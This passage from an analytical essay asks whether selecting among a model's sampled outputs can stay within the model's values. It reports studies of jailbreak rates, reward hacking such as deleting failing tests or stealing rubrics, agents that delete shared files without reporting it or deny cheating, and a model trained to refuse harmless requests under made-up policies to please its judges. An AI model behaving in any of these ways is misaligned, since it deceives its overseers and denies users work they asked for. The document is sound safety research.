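| Subject of the prompt | Model | Proven minimum | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
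| Ingredients of an explosive, for an authorized person | Phi-4 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28.4% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.2% |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.9% |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers to any of these prompts, so it could only establish a minimum probability of zero. The proven minimums are higher, but still far below the upper limits. For the bomb prompt, the true probability could be anywhere from four in ten million to one in twenty. But the results show that these answers were still possible when sampling kept only the top 20 tokens, or the top ten in other runs.

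The definition of harm was also crude. For three of the four prompts, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One of the flagged Wi-Fi answers begins by warning that such hacking is illegal and unethical, then names a common networking package. The proof is sound, but it shows only that the model might use one of the listed terms.

### The same request in other words

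A probability measured on one prompt may not hold for another that means the same thing. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in eight million for a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when the request asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". Another rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%.

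These are the worst of 25 versions, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore checked 100 of the requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers to each version, and found that most of the effect was real. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

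This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the bound. An agent's prompt contains the user's instructions along with files, error messages and the agent's own earlier steps, so its exact wording changes all the time. One response is to estimate how p varies over many prompts and work out how bad the worst is likely to be. If F(τ) is the share of prompts on which the probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of m new prompts exceeds τ is

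$$1-F(\tau)^m.$$

If one prompt in a hundred exceeds the threshold, a run of 100 independently chosen prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues tested this approach by using 30% of 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But the split was random, and both groups contained rewordings of the same requests. The test therefore shows that the approach can forecast the risk for more prompts of a familiar kind, which is easier than forecasting it for a new kind of task.

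All of these experiments used fairly small models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. For large closed models, the nearest comparable figures come from deliberate attacks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. In its tests, the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public attack competition in November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attackers chose their wording to defeat the safety training, so these rates don't measure how often the same models comply with a plain request. They do show that large models still differ widely and that their refusals still fail at measurable rates.

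### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In the refusal experiments, the user asks for something harmful, so the rare harmful answer does what the user asked. In a search for a patch that passes 40 tests, nobody has asked for harm, so a harmful candidate has to depart from what the user wants. How often a model refuses harmful requests therefore may not predict, in either direction, how often it proposes harmful candidates. For example, a model could be very likely to refuse help with a bomb and still delete failing tests.

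Angell and colleagues came closer to this case when they measured two faults that no user had requested, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). They used 20 leading questions for each, including one about the mating habits of a fictitious octopus that lives in trees, because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible probability of producing either fault. That low probability mildly supports the argument that the proposer keeps search safe. In both models they tested, hallucination was much more common than sycophancy.

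The results for agents are less encouraging. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The deletion was a harmful step toward a harmless goal, which is the kind of candidate that matters here. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others that Faisal reports from the same test.

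| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest-ranked models cheated in more than half of their runs, before any evaluator had chosen among candidates. Even at the best rate, 0.8%, the bound is not much use in a search with 100 candidates, because it comes to 100 times 0.8%, or 80%. The order of the leading models is uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and says that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. If all five runs are clean, the cheating rate on that variant could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

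An average also doesn't always show where the cheating happens. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in 20% of runs in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Concentrated cheating does occur. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, often by trying in elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. A developer whose search resembled those tasks would learn little from an average over other tasks.

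Rates also depend heavily on instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, which did not mention cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it, typically because the model had looked up a published solution or read the answer from the testing system's own files. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs, so the measured rate also depends on how carefully someone looks. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across all the models, it cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the warnings than without it.

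*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models. When the prompt said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. It therefore plants opportunities to cheat, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count dependable for the planted opportunities, though an agent may also find others.

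None of this gives the value of p for a particular search, and measuring it can take many runs. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs with no harmful candidates. That is feasible for short answers but expensive for agents that work for hours.

### Disposition or noise

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries. It could have a weak disposition to comply, which safety training reduced but did not remove. A search that selects the harmful output would then stay within the model's values, but those values would not be as good as the developer hoped. Alternatively, random sampling could occasionally pick an unlikely token, and the result would no more express the model's values than a typing error expresses the typist's. In that case, a search that selects the output has gone outside the model's values, and the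 original argument fails.

The rare harmful answers are fluent and on topic, so pure noise cannot explain them. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would form any given 100-token answer with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰⁰, and would almost always be gibberish. In one example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that making a fake ID is illegal and then gave the steps "for educational purposes". The model learned how to write such an answer, but it rarely starts one.

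One experiment by Nazeri and colleagues shows this division unusually clearly. An odd token, "IAA", had a low probability but was consistently among the ten most likely. When sampling happened to pick it, the model went on to give harmful answers, whose content depended on what it had learned. Something similar probably happens whenever an unusual opening replaces a refusal, although one token in one experiment is weak evidence for a general claim.

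The results on rewording also count against treating rare compliance as an accident. If Llama-3.1-8B complies once in eight million tries with one version of a request and in more than a quarter of tries with another, then the first version's wording made compliance rare, and the model had a tendency to comply all along. Someone who favors the noise explanation could reply that a tendency this dependent on a choice of synonym is too unstable to count as a value. I find this reply hard to dismiss, but it applies equally to the model's tendency to refuse, which must be stable for the confinement argument to work.

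Cheating by agents is a clearer case, because random slips would not respond to a warning about disqualification. Cheating becomes less common when the prompt forbids it and more common when other agents have got away with it, and it usually helps the agent obtain a passing score. However, asking a model whether it stands by what it did may not settle whether it approves of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that denies cheating may disapprove of it, may be concealing it, or may have no accurate record of why it acted.

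The distinction does not affect the bound. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring a model's "propensity to cause or contribute to harm", and such a propensity is a rate, whatever produces it. The distinction does matter for predicting which harmful candidates a search will encounter. Slips would be scattered and mostly useless, and an evaluator would usually rank them low. Coherent shortcuts toward a high score are much more dangerous because selection can multiply their rate, and the measurements suggest that they are common among the harmful candidates agents produce.

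## Why a learned model allows actions its teachers would never take

The probabilities in the last section all come from tested prompts. A search can also take a model into situations that nobody tested, where its behavior depends on what it inferred from its training examples. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an excellent imitator of trustworthy people will give some probability to actions those people would never take, and that an optimizer can find and use those actions.

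Their paper is about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a developer adjusts a model's weights to raise its average reward. Unrestrained RL tends to find strange outputs that exploit flaws in the reward, so developers often penalize KL divergence from the starting model. They hope that a system that stays close to a trusted model will behave acceptably. This practice is called KL regularization, and the argument about search rests on much the same hope.

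### Close to the model but not to the people

Suppose a trusted person often chooses between two actions and never takes the second. A model that learned from this person gives the first action a probability of 99.5% and the second 0.5%. The KL divergence of the person from the model is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so by the usual standard the imitation is nearly perfect. A system that samples from the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the second action and the person never does.

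This is the two-outcome example behind Proposition 1 of the paper. The same construction works for any nonzero imitation error, however small. KL divergence therefore doesn't behave like ordinary distance, where two points near a third must be near each other.

Training a model to predict people penalizes it heavily for giving a low probability to something they do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. A developer can therefore expect the people to have a small divergence from the model, but safety requires a small divergence in the other direction, of the final system from the people.

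An optimizer makes the gap matter more. A system that always takes an action with base probability p diverges from the model by ln(1/p). In the example, always taking the forbidden action produces a divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, so any system with a higher divergence limit can do it.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the outcomes were before. They prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximize the flawed score become more likely, even if the model is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A KL limit at least ensures that whatever is impossible under the model remains impossible.

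### What an ideal imitator does in a new situation

Proposition 1 shows only that a gap is possible, but the paper's Theorem 1 gives a reason to expect one in unfamiliar situations. The theorem is about an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction based on every program that could be producing the data. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. Programs that predict the data well gain weight, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

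Suppose that the data records how trusted people act, and that some event E has never happened in it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The proof then goes as follows:

1. For every program that predicts the people's actions, there is a modified version that makes the same predictions until E happens and from then on acts to maximize a score U.
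2. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the modified version starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. Because E has never happened, both versions have made identical predictions, and the data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When E first happens, the modified programs together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

Writing ξ for the imitator and π* for the policy that maximizes the score, this means that for any sequence of actions a after E,

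$$\xi(a)\ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\le \Delta\ln 2 .$$

Δ has four parts: the length of the shortest description of the score, the length of the shortest description of the event, the length of a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must come, and a constant for the planning code. None of them depends on how long the policy will act. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats of divergence, whether the policy then took ten actions or a million. Over a million actions, that is 0.00007 nats each, so a developer who watched only the average divergence per action would hardly notice the switch.

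The penalty arises only once because the imitator also learns from recent actions. After a few actions that fit the score-maximizing programs and not the human ones, the imitator gives most of its weight to the score-maximizing programs and assigns a high probability to the behavior continuing.

More training data helps little. As more events become familiar, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that every moment is new when it arrives, and some very distant moments have short descriptions. The optimizer can also behave just as the imitator would until a suitable event occurs, keeping its KL allowance for afterwards.

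The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy exists within a modest KL limit. A perfect optimizer under that limit would score at least as well, but a weaker one might never find such a policy. Whether a high score is harmful depends on what earns it. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that could obtain the maximum reward by taking control of the process that issues it, and near-maximal reward for those agents would be catastrophic. They do not calculate Δ for any real system, and a program that plans well could easily need far more than 100 bits.

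### The teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent started as the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text, without safety training. The same base model played the student. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

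The usual fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it could ignore the penalty, and with a larger penalty it learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the agent, a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained four agents with the 10-nat budget and three with the 20-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents, which had not learned to obtain much reward.

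With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the agent could fit many into 256 tokens and collect 0.5 for each. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in even more. With 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or make silence certain, but it used almost the whole budget to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

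The first few empty turns accounted for most of the agent's divergence from the base model. After them, the base model predicted that the silence would go on, so continuing it added almost no divergence, just as in the proof. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, which halved the allowance per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, although a smaller allowance might be expected to make the agent behave more normally.

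The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | First one judged better | First one judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against the 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A larger budget made the teacher's behavior both worse and simpler. This fits the theory's claim that simple behavior is especially hard for a predictor to rule out, but it does not confirm the whole argument. In the theorem, the new behavior is simple because "maximize the score" has a short description, whereas silence is simple in its own right. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify this part of the argument.

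Cohen and colleagues also use the budget to estimate how far the agent had moved from the behavior of real people. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, even though it was within 10 nats of the model.

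This is a guess about the data, which they did not search, and it is most convincing for an agent that is nearly always silent. An agent that fell silent in only half of its conversations, and otherwise behaved like the people in the data, would be more than 10 nats away from them only if silence were rarer than about one in two billion among those people. The 20-nat agent was closer to nearly always silent, but the same reasoning applies to it only if the rate is below one in 485 million.

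In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader compared the paper's result to adversarial images, which are pictures changed slightly so that a program misclassifies them. In both cases, an optimizer finds something that is close to normal by one measure but far from normal in the ways people care about.

### The same rule for training and search

The agent's weights changed during training, whereas a search leaves the proposer's weights alone. The two are related through the distribution that KL-regularized training aims for. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive it from the training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Write P for the starting model's distribution, r(y) for the reward of output y, and β for the strength of the penalty.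 The best possible distribution is

$$Q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the objective for any distribution Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The first term on the right is fixed, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when Q equals Q*.

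The formula multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An output with probability zero stays at zero, but a rare output with a high reward can become common. For example, 99% of the coding agent's patches are honest and pass 39 of 40 tests, while the other 1% delete the failing tests and score 100%. The best distribution deletes tests 1.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 11% at β = 0.01, and 60% at β = 0.005. Best-of-10 deleted them 9.6% of the time from the same starting point.

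Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can approximate such a target either by training the model toward it or by filtering the unchanged model's samples. When the evaluator only accepts or rejects, Q* approaches the base distribution restricted to accepted outputs as the penalty shrinks toward zero. Sampling until an output passes produces exactly that distribution. Suppose that 3% of an agent's patches repair the fault, 1% delete the failing tests, and the rest fail. A search that keeps the first passing patch will then use a deletion one time in four, because it discards the failures but leaves the ratio of repairs to deletions unchanged.

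*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that real training can depart from the formula, using a tiny model that multiplies single digits. The evaluator accepted one designated wrong answer per problem, and on average wrong answers made up 12.8% of what it accepted from the starting model. Under the formula, training would leave this share unchanged. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on just one of the 64 problems. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0%, though runs varied widely, and it rose much further at a higher learning rate. This happens because all the problems share one set of weights, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and accepting it makes it more likely. A search with fixed weights has no such interaction, so the formula describes filtering better than it describes training.

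The number of samples still limits what a search can do. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so its KL divergence from the proposer is at most ln n. With 100 samples, the limit is 4.6 nats. A search would need at least 22,000 samples to move as far as the 10-nat agent, and 485 million to move as far as the 20-nat one. The 69-nat switch in the earlier example would take far more samples than is feasible. Best-of-n is therefore much less exposed to Theorem 1 than RL is. A search that selects at every step has less protection, because the caps on how much more likely an output can become multiply across steps. Choosing among ten candidates at each of 31 steps allows up to 71 nats in total.

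### Whether safety training closes the gap

Mixtral had only learned to predict text, and the harm it did was to ignore an imaginary student. A safety-trained model has also received examples and ratings that directly discourage harmful outputs. This can make those outputs much less likely than imitation alone would, and a low enough starting probability seems to protect against later optimization. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator), found that cheating stayed near zero throughout RL after cheating examples were removed from the supervised data, while the model still became good at the real task.

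That result concerns one known cheat in one kind of task, and the researchers could filter it out because they knew what to look for. The theorem is about situations that the training data does not cover. Examples of refusals fit both a model that always refuses and one that refuses only in circumstances like those in the examples. A learner that favors simplicity might give more weight to the first, since it has the shorter description, but an ideal imitator would still give the second some weight. The theorem does not require the trusted data to be ordinary human writing, so it would apply equally to an ideal imitator of perfectly safe assistants.

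The evidence suggests that real safety training often leaves gaps of this kind. In the rewording experiments in the last section, a few synonyms could make a model vastly more likely to comply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, list weak generalization to unfamiliar and adversarial inputs as the first of three shortcomings in current safety training for reasoning models. They had a reason to stress the problem because they were introducing a method meant to fix it, but they also report substantial improvements, which suggests that the size of the gap depends on the training method.

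Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of optimization from a safety-trained starting point in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They took three models that had already been through their developers' full training, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained each one further to score highly with a smaller judge model that imitated the scores of a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, every model ended up with high scores from its own judge and poor scores from gpt-oss-120b. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

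When the judges reasoned before scoring, the Llama model, trained without a KL penalty, learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a 350-word essay on good habits. It invented a policy that forbade the request, then added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern in all 100 outputs they inspected. The stronger judge gave it high scores, and GPT-4.1 preferred the model's outputs to a baseline system's about 90% of the time on a creative writing test. Safety training had presumably made refusals easy for the model to produce, and optimization turned them into a way to deceive judges, so even behavior that comes from safety training can be something the developer didn't want.

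These runs took around a thousand training steps, and each step changed the distribution from which the next samples came. A search that drew a few hundred samples from the original Llama model would be very unlikely to find the full strategy. The experiments therefore show that safety training does not keep a model's outputs acceptable under strong optimization, but they are much weaker evidence about a short search. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give a safety-trained model a fixed total KL budget in an unfamiliar setting, as Cohen and colleagues did with Mixtral.

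### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses about the trusted person, so an action keeps some probability if any hypothesis allows it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed a pessimistic imitator that takes the minimum instead. It keeps the set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

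$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\alpha}\nu(a).$$

Here 𝓜^α is the set of plausible hypotheses, and a smaller α admits more of them. Unless the hypotheses all agree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person to choose the action instead. The table shows an example with three hypotheses and three actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
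|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 40% | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 65% | 30% | 5% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 29% | 0 | 11% |

If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. Proposition 1 shows that ordinary imitators lack this guarantee. If the person would never take an action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and so does any policy within a finite KL budget of the imitator. If requests for help do not count as candidates, a best-of-n search over this imitator's samples would select a harmful action with at most n times the probability that the person would take one. This is the best-of-n bound with the trusted person in place of the model.

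The guarantee holds only if the true description is among the hypotheses from the start and α is small enough to keep it in the plausible set. Neither condition is easy to check, since nobody knows the true description. A smaller α makes the second condition more likely to hold but also leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

In theory, requests for help become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, which means the probability must shrink toward zero. They also simulated an imitator that learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about how the human agent chose. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation on about three-eighths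 of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. But the simulation used a small, known set of hypotheses that included the correct one.

Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The exact version is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible hypotheses. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the collection covers every important possibility. Models trained on similar data could all mistakenly allow the same action, and taking the minimum across them would then allow it too.

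*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a related method that can run on existing models. It favors outputs to which several models assign similar probabilities, and abstains when it finds none. Its risk is at most a chosen multiple of the average risk of the safest models in the group. But even harmless language models may overlap very little in the long texts they produce, so the method could abstain most of the time.

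Pessimism also limits what a system can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people could not do themselves. A reply suggested that if one can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, one can probably extrapolate a notion of normal behavior too. A further reply said that rewards may extend further, since people might happily reward curing malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of the objection and expect their approach to permit "decently-superhuman performance" at most. The same trade-off applies to search. A rare output may be a deleted test or a repair nobody had thought of, and a proposer that never offers anything its teachers might not have done will exclude both.

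## How the evaluator turns rare candidates into chosen ones

When a proposer can suggest both deleting a test and a repair that nobody had thought of, the evaluator determines which one the search returns. The probability of selecting a harmful candidate is at most n times p for every evaluator, but it can lie anywhere between almost zero and that bound.

Suppose each candidate sampled on some prompt has a probability p of 0.001 of being harmful. The table shows how often best-of-n selects a harmful candidate under three evaluators. The first scores every harmful candidate above every harmless one. The second gives scores unrelated to harm. The third scores every harmful candidate below every harmless one, so the search returns a harmful candidate only if all n are harmful.

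| Evaluator | Probability | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks harmful candidates first | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Scores are unrelated to harm | p | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ranks harmful candidates last | pⁿ | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Drawing more samples therefore doesn't increase the risk by itself. Under the second evaluator, a harmful candidate is exactly as likely to win as any other, whether the search draws ten candidates or a thousand. The risk grows only if some feature of the harmful candidates raises their scores.

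The same evaluator can belong in all three rows, depending on the kind of harm. A test suite gives a high score to a patch that deletes the failing tests. An insulting comment in the code doesn't affect the score, and a patch that wipes the project scores very low because every test then fails.

### Average rates and uneven risks

Agents with the same average cheating rate can end up cheating at very different rates once an evaluator selects among their candidates. Gray Swan's lowest average is 0.8% over 25 scenarios. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, an evaluator that always ranks cheating first would select a cheat in about 55% of best-of-100 searches (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). If the agent instead cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, the same evaluator would select a cheat almost every time in that scenario and never elsewhere, which raises the average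 only to about 4%.

The difference arises because selection raises the rate by a smaller factor once p is well above 1/n. Going from 20% to 100% is a fivefold increase, while going from 0.8% to 55% is nearly seventyfold. For a given average, an even spread always produces the highest overall rate after selection. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the overall rate, but not on the rate for a particular kind of task. Here, 55% is far too high for the 24 clean scenarios and far too low for the other one.

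### When high scores and harm go together

A short identity gives the exact condition under which selection increases harm. Write P for the base distribution, Q for the distribution after selection, w for the likelihood ratio Q/P, and c for the hidden cost. Because w averages 1 under P,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\mathbb{E}_P[c]+\mathrm{Cov}_P(w,c).$$

The last term is the covariance between w and c, which is positive when selection tends to favor candidates with higher hidden costs. In best-of-n, w depends on a candidate's rank, and for large n it is high only near the top of the ranking, so the covariance depends mainly on the hidden cost of roughly the top 1/n of candidates. Hidden cost may fall as scores rise among ordinary samples but still be high at the very top.

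The coding agent described earlier repairs the fault in 3% of its patches and deletes the failing tests in 1%. Both kinds of patch score 100%, and the search chooses between tied candidates at random. If the developer instead breaks ties in favor of the patch with the faster test suite, deletions beat repairs, because deleted tests take no time to run.

| Samples | Repair, random ties | Deletion, random ties | Repair, faster suite wins | Deletion, faster suite wins |
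|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 25% | 8% | 24% | 10% |
| 45 | 63% | 21% | 48% | 36% |
| 100 | 74% | 25% | 35% | 63% |
| 500 | 75% | 25% | 1% | 99% |

When ties are broken at random, deletions never win more than a quarter of searches, because honest patches can also reach the top score. With the speed rule, the share of repairs peaks at about 48% and then falls to nearly zero. A developer who compared the two rules with ten samples would see hardly any difference.

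The speed rule also shows how a quantilizer can fail with the wrong cutoff. If it picks from the top half of patches, 92% of its choices don't work. If it picks from the top 4%, three-quarters of its choices are repairs. If it picks from the top 1%, every choice is a deletion. The developer therefore has to find a cutoff strict enough to be useful but loose enough to be safe, without being able to measure the hidden harm.

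If the agent cannot repair the fault, only deletions pass every test, so no cutoff can produce a passing patch without harm. The developer then has to change the score.

An alternative design accepts any candidate whose score is within a few percent of the best possible. This avoids mediocre results, but it is more likely to leave only harmful candidates. Candidates that close to the maximum may together have a tiny probability under the base distribution, so there is no fixed limit on how much the rule can raise their probability.

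### What happens with imperfect reward models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly with reward models, whose predictions of quality are sometimes wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the failure, also called overoptimization, as a decline in true quality beyond some strength of selection, while the reward model's score and the KL divergence from the proposer keep rising.

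The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They then selected answers with the imitations and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

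$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The gain rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. With a proposer of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training examples for the reward model, α and β changed smoothly with the reward model's size, which let the researchers predict where the peak would be for reward models of other sizes.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal way of answering. Their bound depends on two quantities. Coverage, written C, measures how rare the ideal answers are under the base distribution, and a larger value is worse. If 3% of candidates are correct and the ideal policy samples from those, C is 1/0.03, or about 33. The other quantity, ε², is the evaluator's mean squared error on ordinary samples. When quality runs from 0 to 1 and n is large enough relative to C, the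 shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term shrinks as the search becomes more likely to find a good answer, and the second grows as it becomes more likely to find one that the evaluator overrates. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for any n, there are cases where the shortfall is about as large as the second term.

An evaluator with a small average error can therefore still select worthless candidates often. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except on one candidate in a thousand, which is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1, and no other candidate scores as high. This evaluator belongs in the first row of the first table. Its root-mean-square error is only about 3% of the scale, but best-of-1,000 would select a worthless candidate 63% of the time.

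Their experiments show how much accuracy depends on the evaluator. They generated 20,000 answers to each question with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and drew samples of 8,192 from these. The table gives the change in accuracy, relative to a single answer, when each of four reward models selected from the samples.

| Reward model | School math (GSM8K) | Math and chemistry questions (MMLU) | Competition math (MATH) |
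|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With three of the four reward models, search still beat a single answer on every test, even with thousands of candidates. The margins of error are about one percentage point for school math and four to six for the other tests, so the only clear loss is OASST's on school math. Huang and colleagues point out that these tasks suit best-of-n because each answer is either right or wrong. They expect better methods to beat best-of-n by more on tasks such as judging whether a whole proof is correct.

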